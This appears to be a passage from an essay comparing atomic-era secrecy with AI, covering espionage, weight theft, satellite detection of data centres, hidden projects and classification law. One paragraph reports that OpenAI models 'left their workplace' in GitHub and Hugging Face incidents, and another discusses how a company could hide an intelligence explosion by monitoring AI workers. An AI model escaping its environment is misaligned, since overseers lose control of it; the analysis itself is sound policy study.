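| Physical inputs | Uranium ore, reactors, enrichment plants | Specialised chips, electricity, data centres |
| What a thief gains | Designs, which still need factories and fissile material | Weights, which run at once on enough chips, or training methods |
| Tacit knowledge | Needed to build a bomb from stolen documents | Needed to train a new model, but hardly at all to run a stolen one |
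| Expert workforce | 6,000 to 10,000 scientists on the Manhattan Project | Probably tens of thousands worldwide |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| A test that others can detect | A nuclear explosion | None |

Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight" (breakthroughs by talented people) and "grind" (steady progress through money and labour). Scientific work took only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while Oak Ridge and Hanford took 80 per cent. An AI project also needs expensive industrial equipment, but in both fields better methods can reduce the amount needed. Soon after the war, small Soviet and American teams used existing engineering techniques to build working centrifuges, which enriched uranium about 50 times more efficiently than other methods.

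Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that AI methods become half an order of magnitude more efficient each year. This means developers need about a third as much computing as the year before for the same result. At that rate they would need a hundredth as much after four years, and a project that now fills a huge data centre could fit into an ordinary one.

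Aschenbrenner compares stealing the weights of a very advanced model to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. He thought the theft of GPT-4 would matter little, because the thief still wouldn't know how to build its successor. A model that could do AI research on its own would be different, since a country that was far behind could use it to catch up. But the thief would need enough chips to run many copies, so chips would limit the value of stolen weights roughly as uranium limited the value of stolen bomb designs.

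Some of an AI company's know-how is easier to pass on than a craft skill like Lockheed's titanium working, which nobody could have explained in a sentence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at a larger scale. A company therefore pays a lot to learn which ideas work at scale, but an employee could give a rival the answer in a sentence, much as William Cook reportedly did for the French hydrogen bomb.

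Scher puts the number of people who matter to advanced AI research between thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, and tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. A government could watch that many people, and a rival could find many potential recruits among them.

Private ownership has mixed effects on secrecy. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* classifies 35 past American innovations and finds that the government led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of the AI developments. A company has reason to publicise its progress to attract investors, customers and recruits, and its staff can leave for a competitor. But it does not need Congress to approve its budget.

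The US government might still take a larger role. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans at most kinds of thinking. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that such a project could bring forward the growth of AI computing by two years. Its data centres would be very conspicuous, even if the government classified everything inside them.

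AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. Baker describes an international network of 300 stations that listens for nuclear explosions and samples the air for particles from them. But a company can measure a new model's abilities inside its own data centre without producing any signal outside. Outsiders may learn of a powerful model from an accident, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, or from results the company chooses to publish, but neither has to happen soon.

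### Ord's argument about safety research

Ord's estimate of how fast atomic secrets leaked forms part of an argument about AI. He was answering a proposal to make AI more powerful first and work out how to control it just before it reached general intelligence. His argument runs as follows:

1. Key ideas from the British and American atomic programmes leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough.
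2. An AI project would leak at a similar rate even if it raised its security to the level of Los Alamos.
3. Rivals would therefore be only just behind.
4. The leader would have almost no time to spend on safety, so safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of AI research.

The two-year limit is too low even for the atomic bomb, since the idea of using plutonium took almost three years to reach Moscow. Ord himself raises a more serious problem, which is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully. Germany and Japan apparently learned little. Britain and the United States had started their programmes largely out of fear of a German bomb, but they spied surprisingly little on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of 1944.

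The Soviet Union had built its spy networks before the war and could recruit from communist groups. Ord suggests that beliefs other than communism, such as a commitment to open technology, might lead people to leak AI secrets. He guesses that spying will remain highly effective for those who choose to use it. The conviction of Linwei Ding shows that foreign companies can get an insider's help. No public evidence shows that any state has had a source in an AI company as valuable as Klaus Fuchs.

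Ord's estimate could be about right for AI even without such a source. AI companies can hire a rival's staff, study its products and read whatever it still publishes. The gap between closed and open-weight models falls within his range, although much of the catching up may not involve leaks.

The evidence supports Ord's doubts about security. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale, where level 4 would give a company some chance against the most capable states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation of security at AI data centres and developers, warned that attackers could steal models from today's top data centres and probably from the most advanced ones under construction, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

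Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks AI companies could protect their ideas. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, so it could vet and monitor them closely. He adds that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could explain in an hour. But those firms may never have faced a determined intelligence agency, and any that lost their secrets would have little reason to say so. Limiting secrets to a few trusted people would not have stopped Fuchs either, because his work required him to know much of what he stole.

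The weakest step in Ord's argument is the claim that rivals who have the ideas will be only just behind. The Soviet Union had details of the plutonium bomb within months of the first American test, but it needed almost four years to make the plutonium and test its own bomb. For AI, the delay would depend on how many chips the rival already had.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of progress implies that a rival with methods two months out of date would need roughly 20 per cent more computing power to match the leader, and one two years out of date would need roughly ten times as much. A rich company could make up the 20 per cent quite easily. Stolen weights could close the gap completely, which stolen documents never did for the Soviet Union.

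"Almost no time" applies only to the short end of Ord's range. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would give a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would give none. Ord's practical advice is still sound, because nobody can know in advance how long a lead will last. Early safety research is useful however long the lead is, but a plan to leave it until the end fails if the lead is short or the research takes longer than expected.

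### Evidence that would expose a project

The largest AI data centres are easy to see in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes signs such as huge halls, rows of backup generators, electrical substations and clusters of large cooling fans. Analysts can follow construction by comparing images over months. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

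Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits, then counts cooling fans to estimate how much power a site uses. In November 2025 it estimated that its map covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The map could easily miss sites under 100 megawatts, and a site's true cooling capacity could be half or double Epoch's estimate. An intelligence agency would have better images and could intercept communications, so it could find a larger share.

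Analysts can find a building without knowing its purpose. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside a data centre. Epoch often cannot tell which company is renting one. American analysts had similar difficulty identifying the purpose of the building that housed Syria's reactor.

Sales records could help detect a secret AI project, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips by finding the giant data centres and following chip manufacturers' customer records.

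The black market is an obvious weakness in manufacturers' records of where chips go. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relies on permit documents in which operators in Xinjiang and Qinghai stated which chips they intended to use. The documents exposed the plans but did not show that the operators had obtained the chips. If the operators bought them on the black market, the manufacturer's records would not show where they ended up.

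People may provide better evidence of a secret project than buildings do. Scher's proposed detection measures include interviews with researchers, search warrants, and financial intelligence about hiring and chip rentals. He also suggests protecting and paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

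In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspected a secret atomic bomb programme because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. A drop in publications would be a weaker clue to a secret AI project now, because leading AI companies already withhold most of their methods.

### How a project might escape notice

Scher concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than past work on weapons of mass destruction. Data centres and chips are its only inputs with much physical presence, and research can require very few chips. He cites Peter Barnett's analysis of two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind them using less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Scher knows of no way to find every group of computers that small.

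Someone with eight chips could discover a promising method, but not necessarily build a leading model in secret, because they would need many more chips to find out whether the method worked at a larger scale. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He therefore had no obvious motive to exaggerate how hard such a halt would be to verify.

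A known company might also hide its progress even if its buildings are visible. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers how a company could conceal an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and quickly surpass human ability. A handful of senior scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. The company could monitor those workers completely and erase their memories. It could move human staff to other projects to avoid a sudden, suspicious wave of departures.

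The company might not need new buildings either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses how AI systems could become much more capable through better software on existing chips. From outside, a data centre doing this research would look much like one serving customers.

Such a company would still need money. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives a main cost range of $10 billion to $100 billion, though it considers anything from $70 million to $2 trillion plausible. The company could keep selling weaker models to pay for the work. It might also offer limited access to a few very profitable businesses, such as trading firms, although each new customer could be another source of leaks.

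An employee who wanted to warn the public might struggle to be believed, because people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. In a discussion of the essay, a reader suggested that a whistleblower could take proof, such as research produced by the model or internal messages about it. The essay's author then became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers. The essay's overall judgement is that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

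In 2026, OpenAI's models left their workplace in the GitHub and Hugging Face incidents, which weakens the essay's assumption that AI workers cannot do so. AI workers might therefore reveal a secret by accident, even if they never decide to blow the whistle. Human staff have also kept talking to reporters about unreleased models.

### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. One risk is that a country might sign the agreement and continue development in secret.

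In the scenario, a hidden project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips, or 0.25 per cent of the world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world total goes to AI research and development, so the hidden project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that open projects use for this work.

This is still more than 60,000 times the eight H100s that, according to Scher's paper, were enough for many new methods. The group expects slow progress anyway, because it considers computing power a key driver of AI development. The scenario also relies more on adding chips than on inventing better methods, partly because methods, unlike chips, could leak to a hidden project.

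If the estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of chips applied to all 200 million, 3 million would be missing, six times as many as the hidden project has. The project's smaller figure is reasonable if many different owners hold the untraced chips, or if governments count the chips while fewer exist. A government that gathered most of the missing chips would have a much larger project than the scenario assumes.

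The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a hidden project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough. It expects detection to become more likely as lie detectors and methods of checking computers improve, and expects to be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. That confidence depends on inventions that may not be developed. Scher notes that scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening people.

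A reader of the scenario objected that a hidden project does not have to win to be worthwhile. China might sign the agreement just to slow the United States down, and keep a secret project in case it succeeded. The objection is less convincing if discovery would end the agreement, because the agreement would then no longer restrain the United States.

Baker is also fairly optimistic about checking AI agreements, but he considers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips. He thinks that if governments prepared well, they could make the main difficulties no greater than those they managed in nuclear arms control. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and a limited inspection system they could expand later. His conclusion is compatible with Scher's, because inspectors might find a huge training run and still miss a few researchers testing ideas.

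### Locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to protect their model weights and their methods. For the most advanced models, he proposes data centres with no outside network connection, guards on the level of a secure military base, strict vetting, and offices built for classified work. He thinks companies could defend themselves against ordinary commercial spying, but would need government help to stop a state that made stealing AI its top priority.

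He accepts that security would slow research, but argues that keeping an advantage while working at 90 per cent of the speed is better than losing it. A company competing with other American companies might not choose such security by itself, because it would bear the delay while the whole country shared the benefit. This is a good reason for common rules, although the 10 per cent slowdown is only an example and nobody has shown how much such security would slow research.

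The proposal assumes that secrets leak easily now and would leak much less with enough effort. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within one or two years. That period has passed, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right, because a successful spy would keep quiet. Better security would not stop rivals from rediscovering ideas independently or learning from what companies such as DeepSeek publish.

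### Classifying AI research

Some people have suggested classifying AI research the way the United States classifies nuclear weapons information. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act and its "born secret" doctrine a reasonable precedent. They think that Congress would have to pass a new law and that the usual process for making detailed rules might be too slow for AI.

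The First Amendment would be a larger obstacle. A ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, like the injunction against *The Progressive*, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be hard to show for a training method that makes models slightly better, because any serious harm would depend on what other people later built with the method and how they used it.

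Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect model weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody reads as an argument. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program. A trial court agreed that software could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and the question remains unsettled.

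University research would probably have stronger protection from government restrictions than company research. The most advanced research now happens mainly in companies, so the government might find it easier to restrict the work it cares about most. But these companies already withhold most of their methods, so a classification law might affect them less than it would affect academics and smaller developers, who still publish.

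Classification assumes that publication is an important route for leaks and that outsiders are not close to the same result. Both assumptions were more plausible for bomb design in 1946 than they are for AI now. An American law could not stop Chinese companies from publishing, and it would not by itself stop a spy from stealing secrets or an employee from passing on what they remember.

### Openness between rivals

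In 1944 Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. According to Ord, he persuaded President Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord thinks that, in retrospect, the West had little to lose by sharing the secret, because Soviet spies already had access to it. Churchill did not know that, and sharing the secret might not have prevented the Cold War.

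A later American offer, the Baruch Plan of 1946, also failed. It would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work, but according to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A leading AI company or country that offered to share might face the same suspicion, especially if it kept most of the chips.

Some AI proposals call for openness with everyone, including rivals. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges companies to publish more about the science and abilities of their models, partly so that outside experts can work on safety and security. It presents this as a return to what American AI companies used to do. *AI 2040* goes further and has developers share their research with one another, so that nobody gains a lead through a secret method. A critic of the plan replied that if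 the agreement collapsed, dozens of laboratories, rather than one, might be able to build superintelligence.

The case for openness is strongest if rivals will soon learn the methods anyway, because the leader then loses little by sharing them. If secrets could last for years, the leader would lose much more by sharing them, and so would anyone relying on that lead to make the technology safer.

Threats of sabotage might also restrain a race, but only if rivals can see each other's work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a scenario where countries hold back from building very powerful AI because others threaten to sabotage the attempt. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough for rival governments to monitor progress and interfere. The measures Aschenbrenner wants could therefore make a model safer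 from theft but this deterrence less stable, because a government that cannot see a rival's project may assume the worst and attack too early, or notice the danger too late.
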